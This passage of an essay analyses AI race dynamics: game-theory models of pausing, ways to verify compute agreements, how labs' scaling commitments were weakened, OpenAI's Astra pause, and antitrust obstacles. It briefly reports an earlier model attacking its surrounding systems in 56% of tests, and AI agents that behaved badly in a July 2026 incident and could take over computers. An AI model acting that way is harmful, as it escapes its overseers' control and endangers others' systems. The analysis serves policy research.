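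All of this assumes both companies know the hazard. Suppose Birch believes it is only 0.02. Birch then thinks racing is worth 8.3 and pacing only 5, so Alder would be threatening Birch with the outcome Birch prefers. A stopping point is therefore much easier to enforce if the evidence that triggers it also raises Birch's estimate of the danger. If the evidence convinces only Alder, the companies need some other penalty to enforce the stopping point.

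Fudenberg and Koh also assume that companies lose only their profits in a disaster. Managers who care about their own lives, or anyone else's, should be willing to pace at a lower hazard. But the companies in the model can see exactly where the safety threshold is, while real companies would have to rely on an agreed line that might be in the wrong place.

### When the leader would rather keep going

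The pacing strategy requires the leader to let its rival catch up. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, the model's formulas imply that Birch will do this only if its lead is less than about 0.9 years of full-speed progress. Alder would take about 1.8 years to close a lead of that size, because Birch keeps moving at half speed. If the lead is longer, the profits Birch would lose by waiting outweigh the safety it would gain.

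Birch might instead propose that both companies advance at the speed of the threshold and keep the current gap between them. However long its lead, Birch would do better this way than by racing. But Alder would have to stay behind permanently, even though catching up adds no danger in this model, so it could reasonably ask for something in return.

The companies may also fail to stop if the line comes too late. If both are already above the threshold, they remain exposed to disaster and their profits don't grow while they wait for safety research to catch up. At a hazard of 0.15, two companies that are level would rather race on than pause if the wait is longer than about a year. A safety margin therefore also helps keep the companies willing to comply, since each month they overshoot makes stopping less attractive.

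### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Other models reach quite different conclusions about whether rivals would stop, largely because of what they assume a state gains by racing alone.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains one of the most pessimistic models of whether rivals would stop. In it, a state's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always becomes less secure, so both states cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the chance of a catastrophe, so neither state in the model has a reason to stop, however dangerous AI becomes.

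Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between the United States and a rival to build superintelligence would be disastrous for both countries. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race claim, the other country would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of the system would also threaten the country that built it. Even if it could be controlled, the few people in charge might gain enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country should want to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so, which game theorists call a trust dilemma.

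In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. These numbers fit their argument if a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing. Holding back is better if p is above one in nine, so a state would need only quite weak evidence that its rival will hold back. But if racing alone paid 12 instead of 2, each state would race whatever it believed about the other.

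Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a race is rational. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it doesn't build, it expects a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building was below 10%. The case for restraint depends on each government both fearing the technology and having some confidence that its rival will hold back. The paper's conclusion is weaker for governments that think they could win safely.

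Roussel and colleagues allow for both possibilities. They describe four strategic "worlds". The harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win, largely determines which world the two states are in. The ranges below follow from their formulas, assuming that the winner takes everything and that technological uncertainty is at the lower level.

| World | What the states do | Example |
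|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Evenly matched, cost below 1.6 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause | Evenly matched, cost from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect | Evenly matched, cost above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the weaker state races | Leader has a 90% chance of winning, cost from 1.0 to 3.7 |

The Trust world is the one Katzke and Futerman describe, and it covers a wide range. An agreement could do the most good there, because both states want to stop and need only enough confidence in each other to do so. In the Preemption world, the states need something that changes what they gain by racing. In the Subversion world, the weaker state is the one that has to be persuaded.

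These results depend heavily on the assumption that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. The states also choose only once, so neither can punish the other for breaking a promise. Both face the same known cost, and Roussel and colleagues suggest that future models should let the states hold different beliefs about it. Alder and Birch would be a natural case for such a model, since Alder could see a Trust world where Birch sees a reason to race.

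### Finding a violation in time

A threat to respond works only if the other side learns of the breach soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where each company can hide its progress until it deploys a model. A company that breaks the agreement can then build a lead before its rival responds. With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers unchanged, their formula implies that pacing can survive if the delay is no longer than about 1.8 years. At a hazard of 0.12, the limit falls to about eight months because the companies have less to gain from pacing. With hidden progress, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard.

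Real companies could probably tolerate much less delay. In this version of the game, hidden models create neither profit nor danger until their developer deploys them, but the main model behind the July 2026 incident was an internal prototype. Companies in the game also don't progress faster as their models improve. If AI speeds up AI research, a few months of secrecy could give a company much more than a few months' lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR's, could shorten or remove the delay.

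An agreement can deter cheating even if detection is imperfect. In an example from Gan, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and nobody responds in time, and 1 in an open race. If the chance of timely detection is q, cheating is worth 1 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q), and it stops being attractive once q reaches 32%. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That may be acceptable if the only purpose is deterrence, but governments that fear a single violation could end in catastrophe would want a much higher chance of detection.

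Monitoring must also cost less than the countries gain by cooperating. As computing power grows during a pause, inspectors must find violations faster to keep deterring them, which makes monitoring more expensive. In Gan's main example, the cost exceeds the gain after 18.9 months. If both countries also carry out the same verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Without that research, halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

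The two countries' computing power also matters. In Gan's model, a country six months behind would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12 if the two had equal computing power. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Countries could begin with fairly simple inspections. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They thought this could be done immediately if countries gave inspectors access. Inspectors could also limit how quickly groups of chips exchange data with the outside. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but a slow external link. They could still run a model that answers users' questions, but they would be inefficient for a large training run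 spread across many sites.

Other methods were less ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote. A trusted facility could rerun some of a company's declared computations to check the stated results, but both countries would have to trust the facility with secret code. Chips could report their location by measuring how long signals took to travel to known servers, but only if nobody could tamper with the chips. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though one kind of secure device that could be added to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. They also recommended programs to protect and interview whistleblowers. Such programs have strong precedents and can help check almost any promise.

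Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detection because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers that satellites could see. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, since developers are learning to spread one training run across many smaller sites. Tracking chips seems safer, because a state that wanted to break an agreement would have a strong reason to avoid building one conspicuous site.

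Governments may refuse inspections even if the inspection technology works. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. Katzke and Futerman think governments could manage this risk for superintelligence by keeping its training off the computers that armed forces use for other AI work. That separation would be harder if the military work relied on the same general-purpose models.

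### Who stops first?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a company that stops can never restart, so it can't threaten to race again. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would no longer gain by continuing even if its rival stood still. That point can come well after both would have done better to stop together, because until then each can still gain by pulling ahead. If they find out only after a delay, the company that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger continues too. With a long enough delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain.

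Faster detection doesn't solve this completely. Each company would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that suspect their rival might never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up detection can at first make matters worse, because a company loses less by waiting for confirmation. It helps only once detection is fast enough.

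Alder and Birch could reduce this problem by having the technical body order both companies to stop at the same time. If inspectors were already in place, each company could soon confirm that the other had obeyed. It would also help if the companies could restart, because a company that stopped first would then be at risk only until it discovered that the other hadn't stopped.

### Restarting and other penalties

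If Birch breaks the agreement, Alder can resume development. This is the simplest penalty because Alder doesn't need permission from a court or help from another government. The threat can deter Birch only if Birch expects Alder to carry it out. In Gan's example, a country that discovers a violation resumes because it gets 1 by resuming and 0.6 by continuing to wait. More generally, Alder will resume only if the position it recovers is worth more than the cost of development and the extra risk of catastrophe. If Alder believes that a second racer would greatly increase the danger, it may prefer to wait, and Birch may guess this.

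A threat to race forever also works badly when measurements are unreliable, because one false alarm could permanently end an agreement that both companies had obeyed. Alder and Birch could instead allow a response that lasts only until inspectors confirm that the violation has stopped and the companies settle what to do about any lead it produced. This would make cheating slightly more tempting, but it would let the agreement survive a mistake.

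As the example with a hazard of 0.02 showed, resuming work may not deter a company that thinks racing is safe. Birch valued racing at 8.3 and pacing at 5, so it would stop only if it expected an additional penalty of at least 3.3 times its current annual profit, even if detection were immediate and certain. A court or regulator could impose such a penalty on a company. Between states, the penalty might be losing trade or access to chips, but governments would have to agree to impose it while worrying about the violator's growing power.

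Rivals could decide in advance that penalties will take effect unless they agree to stop them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent. Under that deal, a participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue lifting them. With this rule, rivals wouldn't need a new agreement to punish a violator. But the rule also makes a false accusation more dangerous, so an AI agreement that used it would need a reliable judge and a short appeal period.

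Katzke and Futerman expect states to need little formal enforcement because the fear of a race, and of the war it could bring, should be enough to make them stop. This follows from the payoffs they assume, in which racing alone is worth very little. In Roussel and colleagues' Preemption world, the same fear won't stop states.

### Sharing the benefits

Companies or states could also make racing less attractive by giving the loser a share of what the winner gains. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the loser of a safe race gets nothing, a mutual pause between evenly matched states becomes stable once the harm from losing control reaches 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit, that threshold falls to 0.8. For a state with only a 10% chance of winning, the same share lowers the threshold from about 3.7 to 2.3. Sharing therefore helps most where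 the weaker side would otherwise take desperate risks.

Profit-sharing can also make secrecy less tempting. In the example based on *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, suppose a profit-sharing rule lowers α from 0.5 to 0.4 and β from 0.3 to 0.2. The companies gain as much as before by advancing together, so they still prefer pacing only if the hazard is above 0.1. But each gains less by pulling ahead, so at a hazard of 0.15, pacing can hold despite about 3.1 years of hidden progress instead of 1.8.

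The difficulty is that the winner has to compensate the others after it has won. A company could be bound by contract to pay and would still be subject to the courts. A state whose AI had given it a decisive military advantage might ignore its promises. The parties can reduce this risk by exchanging some of the benefits early, such as access to current models or a stake in each other's computing facilities. They can't exchange most of the benefits of a system that doesn't exist yet, so the weaker side also needs some reason to believe the leader will behave well later.

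### Can the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Although this assurance differs from a promise to stop development, it could help a stopping point hold, because a country that fears the leader less has less reason to race or to attack the leader's data centers.

Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. A country with vastly more power has less to fear from those it made the promise to, and a fine that seems large today could be trivial to an economy that AI has transformed. The country's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or the old ones find domination has become easy. Adversaries must therefore trust the people who will control the system later, whom they may not know.

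Some familiar ways of showing good intentions would therefore reveal little. Suppose a peaceful government spends a large sum to demonstrate its restraint. An aggressive government would be willing to spend the same amount, or perhaps more, to avoid being attacked before it gained its advantage, so the spending wouldn't help adversaries tell the two apart.

A penalty that the leader faces only if it breaks its promise is better. In Patell and Guest's simplest model, this penalty must be at least as large as everything an aggressive leader would gain by exploiting its advantage. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be large enough, especially since voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise to an adversary. AI companies have already revised public commitments to stop.

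The leader could instead put something valuable beyond its control. For example, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Nobody would have to decide when to return them, as they would with a deposit, because the United States could keep using them there indefinitely. But a country with overwhelming military power might take the chips back by force, and few governments would now accept such an arrangement.

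Another approach is to build AI systems that refuse to help with an attack. Developers can't yet guarantee that a system will refuse, and adversaries would have to verify that the known systems had the restriction and that no secret ones lacked it. The restriction would also have to carry over to every system they helped design. Making the restriction impossible to remove could create a new danger, because developers might later need to correct a mistake in the system's goals.

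Patell and Guest acknowledge that these measures would probably not reassure an adversary that was certain the leader would become dominant and had hostile intentions. Real governments are likely to be less certain. If China thinks American dominance is only possible, or would be temporary, moderately reducing the chance of an attack might be enough to keep it from taking desperate measures. Restraint is therefore easier to demonstrate before the leader has the power it is promising not to abuse, and so is commitment to the agreement to stop.

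### Why a lasting agreement can be harder to reach

Most of these remedies work better if the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time. A company that will gain from cooperation for many years has more to lose by cheating once. Political scientists call the weight people give to future dealings "the shadow of the future."

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out a disadvantage of a long shadow of the future. States must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and if they expect the terms to last, each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

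Suppose a pact produces benefits of 10 a year, and Alder can accept a share of 4 now or spend six months demanding 6. Alder would lose 2 in benefits by holding out, with an even chance of success. If the pact will last one year from signing, the expected gain from holding out is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is less than the loss, so Alder should accept. If it will last ten years, the expected gain is 10, so Alder should hold out. Birch can make the same calculation, so they may spend months demanding incompatible terms, although either division would be better for both than a race.

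Fearon thinks this helps explain the arms competition of the early Cold War. It could be more dangerous with AI, because the companies would keep building while they argued. Six months of bargaining could use up the whole safety margin, and a company that expected to be ahead by then would have another reason to delay.

The effect also makes it harder to choose how long an agreement should last. If the agreement is short, the parties have less reason to fight over its terms, but also less reason to keep them. If it is long, the veil of uncertainty helps, because companies that sign early don't know which terms to hold out for. They will still fight over anything whose effect they can predict, such as who pays for inspections or whether a company may finish the model it is already training.

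## What became of AI companies' own stopping commitments

AI companies have been promising since 2023 to stop work under certain conditions, so there is now some evidence about whether developers keep commitments they made early. This evidence is weaker than a real pact would give, because a company that makes a promise alone chooses the conditions, decides whether they have been met, and can rewrite the promise later.

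### What the companies promised

Anthropic went first, in September 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its existing models at level 2. A model would count as level 3 if, after improvements costing less than 1% of its training budget, it could do either of two things:

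- substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could do with search engines and textbooks
- succeed at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help

Before training such a model, Anthropic would secure its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. It would deploy the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If its ability to build models advanced faster than these protections, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

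The policy also had a safety margin. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computation. It aimed to design the tests so that models would trigger them at least a sixfold increase before the dangerous threshold. Effective compute could therefore grow fourfold between tests and still be a factor of 1.5 below that threshold. If a model triggered a test before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training until it had put them in place or shown that the test was too cautious.

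This clause had all five parts of a stopping point, which is rare. But Anthropic was its own judge, and its board could amend the policy after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic did rule out using the dangers of other companies' models to justify dangers in its own, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

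In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each organisation to set thresholds at which its models' risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below them.

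The signatories agreed on what to do if a threshold was crossed, but each could choose its own indicator and level. If one company set its threshold at a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe and another at one in ten, both could keep the promise without settling their disagreement. They could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds more precisely. It sets two, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. For example, self-improvement becomes Critical if AI lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At any Critical threshold, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

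Under the same document, if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

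Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10. If one developer, Alder, requires an 8 and another, Birch, releases a similar system with a 3, a clause like OpenAI's might let Alder drop to a 4. Birch couldn't then use the same clause to go lower, because Alder would still be more careful. The clause prevents developers from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but it can let the least careful developer determine how far the others lower theirs.

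### How Anthropic's promise changed

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company revised the policy several times before giving up its main promise. In October 2024, it turned the self-copying threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt more tests, because it no longer thought the ability required level 3 protections. It also dropped the sixfold margin, saying that nobody could yet tell how large the margin should be. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop, and it put level 3 protections into effect for the first time.

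Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change and added thresholds, including one for models that can speed up AI research. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the October 2024 version weakened the policy in another way, by widening the emergency exception. Anthropic could now lower its protections if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Its promise therefore depended on what its rivals did, much as OpenAI's later did.

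Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise to pause when Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptably low. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will maintain its level 3 protections, but the much stronger security that might stop a state from stealing a model is now a recommendation. Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

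Anthropic also raised one of its thresholds. Under the old policy, the next threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 8, still has an appendix containing two promises to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them.

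Suppose Alder has adopted these rules and has two close rivals, one careful and one careless. The first promise doesn't apply because Alder has no significant lead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival is careless. So the promises don't cover a close race that includes a careless company, which is where restraint is hardest.

Anthropic's new policy is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for competitors' actions. Anthropic can fairly reply that it explained the change publicly, as the commitments require, but this shows that the commitments ruled out little.

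### Why the promise didn't last

Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0 of the policy. The people who rewrote it understood the method well, so ignorance or carelessness does not adequately explain the change.

One explanation is that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of version 3.0. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

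When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter protections anyway. But the uncertainty weakened the hope that reaching a threshold would give it the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act as well.

The evidence is mixed for another explanation, that rivals did not reciprocate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that had followed Anthropic by 2026. California, New York and the European Union began to require such frameworks by law. But Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help with protections no company could manage alone, and it found that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness.

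Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. It withdrew its promise to pause because it expected this to happen, though it acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

The remaining explanation is that Anthropic's incentives changed as the most demanding protections it had promised came closer to being required. Anthropic could manage the level 3 protections. But the strongest security standard in a RAND report is "currently not possible", according to a passage that Anthropic quotes, and would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2023, a promise to pause until such protections existed placed almost no burden on Anthropic, because the models that would need them were several generations away. By 2026, keeping that promise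 might have meant an open-ended halt. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive protections or a pause.

AI companies kept the commitments that were easier to keep and dropped the promise of an open-ended halt before any of them had to carry it out. Rivalry and incentives explain this pattern better than ambiguity does. Telling rivalry and incentives apart is much harder, because most of what a company loses by pausing alone is what its rivals gain. A company that sincerely feared careless competitors and one that cared only about revenue would both have dropped the promise. If they ever gained a clear lead, only the sincere company should slow down.

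Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had already been unlikely to pause, and that admitting this is better than maintaining a commitment it would not follow. They also value the risk reports, which cover some internal models as well as public ones. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

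Their most important observation is that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, the company began with strong protections and could lower them if competitors did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. If Alder and Birch both adopted the new rule, each could wait indefinitely for the other to go first.

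### When OpenAI reached its own line

OpenAI had to act on its promise in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and announced this the next day. It paused the work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required this slowdown.

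OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes how the restrictions required expensive engineering work and delayed the company's research. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The restrictions were partly a response to the Hugging Face incident, so we can't attribute all of these effects to the framework.

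On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. As evidence, it cited a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI's previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

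OpenAI did better than ignore its commitment. It found that Astra might have reached a threshold it had published more than a year earlier, told the public within a day, and held back valuable work. But OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had reached the threshold, chose the safeguards that would let work resume, and decided that they were sufficient, all within 25 days. Read strictly, "halt further development" might also have required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until the standard was ready. If Birch had such a clause, Alder could not make Birch follow the stricter reading.

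### Would people in 2023 have stopped here?

The retroactive test asks what people would have promised a few years ago. Hindsight is less likely to distort the answer if we use promises they actually wrote, because nobody drafting a policy in 2023 could have tailored it to the models of 2026.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic guessed that level 4 might involve AI becoming the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, or a model that would give a massive boost to a malicious AI program that stole it. By September 2026, Astra could find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turn them into a working attack. That month, Amodei wrote that AI's ability to build the next generation of AI was the main reason for much faster progress. A reader from 2023 would probably have thought at least one of these level 4 conditions was close. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic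 would then have had to pause training until it had defined level 4 and put its security measures in place.

That doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have paused. It warned in 2023 that its guesses about higher levels were speculative, and people have learned a lot since then. People may lower a standard because they have got used to a danger or because they have learned that the danger is smaller than they feared.

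The reasons a company gives for a change can help tell these apart. When Anthropic downgraded its self-copying threshold in 2024, it argued that the ability was less dangerous than it had assumed, so it at least presented the change as something it had learned. When it dropped the promise to pause in 2026, it argued that pausing alone would not reduce the risks, not that the risks had turned out to be small. The retroactive test is most useful against the second kind of change, where the company's estimate of the danger stays the same and only its response gets weaker.

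### From "we will stop" to "we will if you do"

After version 3.0, Anthropic's public offers to pause depended more openly on what its competitors did. In a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, which Felstead quotes, the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It wanted several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. It added that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

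Those are most of the parts of a stopping point, but Anthropic didn't specify them, and "We expect that we would" is more a forecast than a promise. Still, the offer addressed the reason earlier appeals had failed. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies took up the same problem in their *Pacing the Frontier* statement.

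Amodei went further in a September essay. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. The essay describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents more capable than those in the July incident, but just as badly behaved, could take over computers across the internet.

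The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That was a sensible place to begin, because rivals can respond to a pause only if they can see it. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies added their support within two days.

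By the second essay, at the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei now proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. Anthropic also adopted its 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

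In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the voluntary wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop the car. He likened Amodei's first plan to slowing to 50, and after reading the second essay he changed the 50 to 85.

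Some arithmetic supports the complaint. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The voluntary wait is best understood as a rehearsal that shows whether a company can separate one kind of research from the rest of its work.

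Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a different complaint, that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for a stopping point because a developer that is confident it can build AI safely will see a slowdown as a way to do the work properly and may never ask what evidence should make it stop.

### Who gains from a slower pace?

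In September, many readers noticed that Amodei, who was calling for a slowdown, ran the leading company, Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit two quarters in a row, and was preparing to go public. Karpf agreed that unrestrained competition was dangerous and was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

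Karpf wants the public to have more control over AI companies, but the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns that more control will protect the biggest of them. It accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors, and compares him to makers of brand-name drugs who design an approval process so expensive that cheaper generics never reach the market. It objects in particular to restrictions on open-source models and to giving the federal government power to block models that fail safety tests.

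Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation for years despite such accusations, and has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead. Amodei also asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei concedes that this "race to the top" works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

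Bargaining theory gives the critics some support. A pause that preserves everyone's position suits the leader, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, so we would expect a self-interested leader to propose one. But a sincerely worried leader would propose one too. A voluntary delay is better evidence of sincerity because it disadvantages only Anthropic, though perhaps not by much. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do much harm. Rivals can judge the proposal without knowing Amodei's motives by asking whether its terms would still bind Anthropic if the company fell behind.

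### When agreeing to stop may be illegal

Even rivals that sincerely want to pause together face a legal obstacle in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, which a joint pause closely resembles.

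Felstead's analysis shows how much depends on the design:

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops the others' work |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with one another | High, because a court might condemn it without considering its purpose |
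| A law requires every developer to stop at a threshold | Largely absent, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause work also create the legal risk. If Alder and Birch promise to notify each other, inspect each other and penalise violations, those promises are strong evidence that they have an agreement.

Companies that agreed to pause AI development together might not escape antitrust liability by appealing to safety. A professional association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that prevented a catastrophe, but a company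 would still have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. Felstead warns that fear of such lawsuits may deter even joint safety testing and information sharing.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

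According to Felstead, companies that each decide independently to slow down face little legal risk. But a conditional promise is hard to keep independent. If one company announces that it will slow down when a rival does, and the rival publicly welcomes the idea, a plaintiff can describe the exchange as an offer and an acceptance. The move from unilateral to conditional promises may therefore have improved the companies' strategic position while increasing their legal risk.

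The government could reduce the problem without exempting AI companies from antitrust law. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. However, guidance wouldn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. A law that set its own capability thresholds would be the cleanest solution, and the companies would also not have to trust one another's promises.

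### What a binding agreement would change

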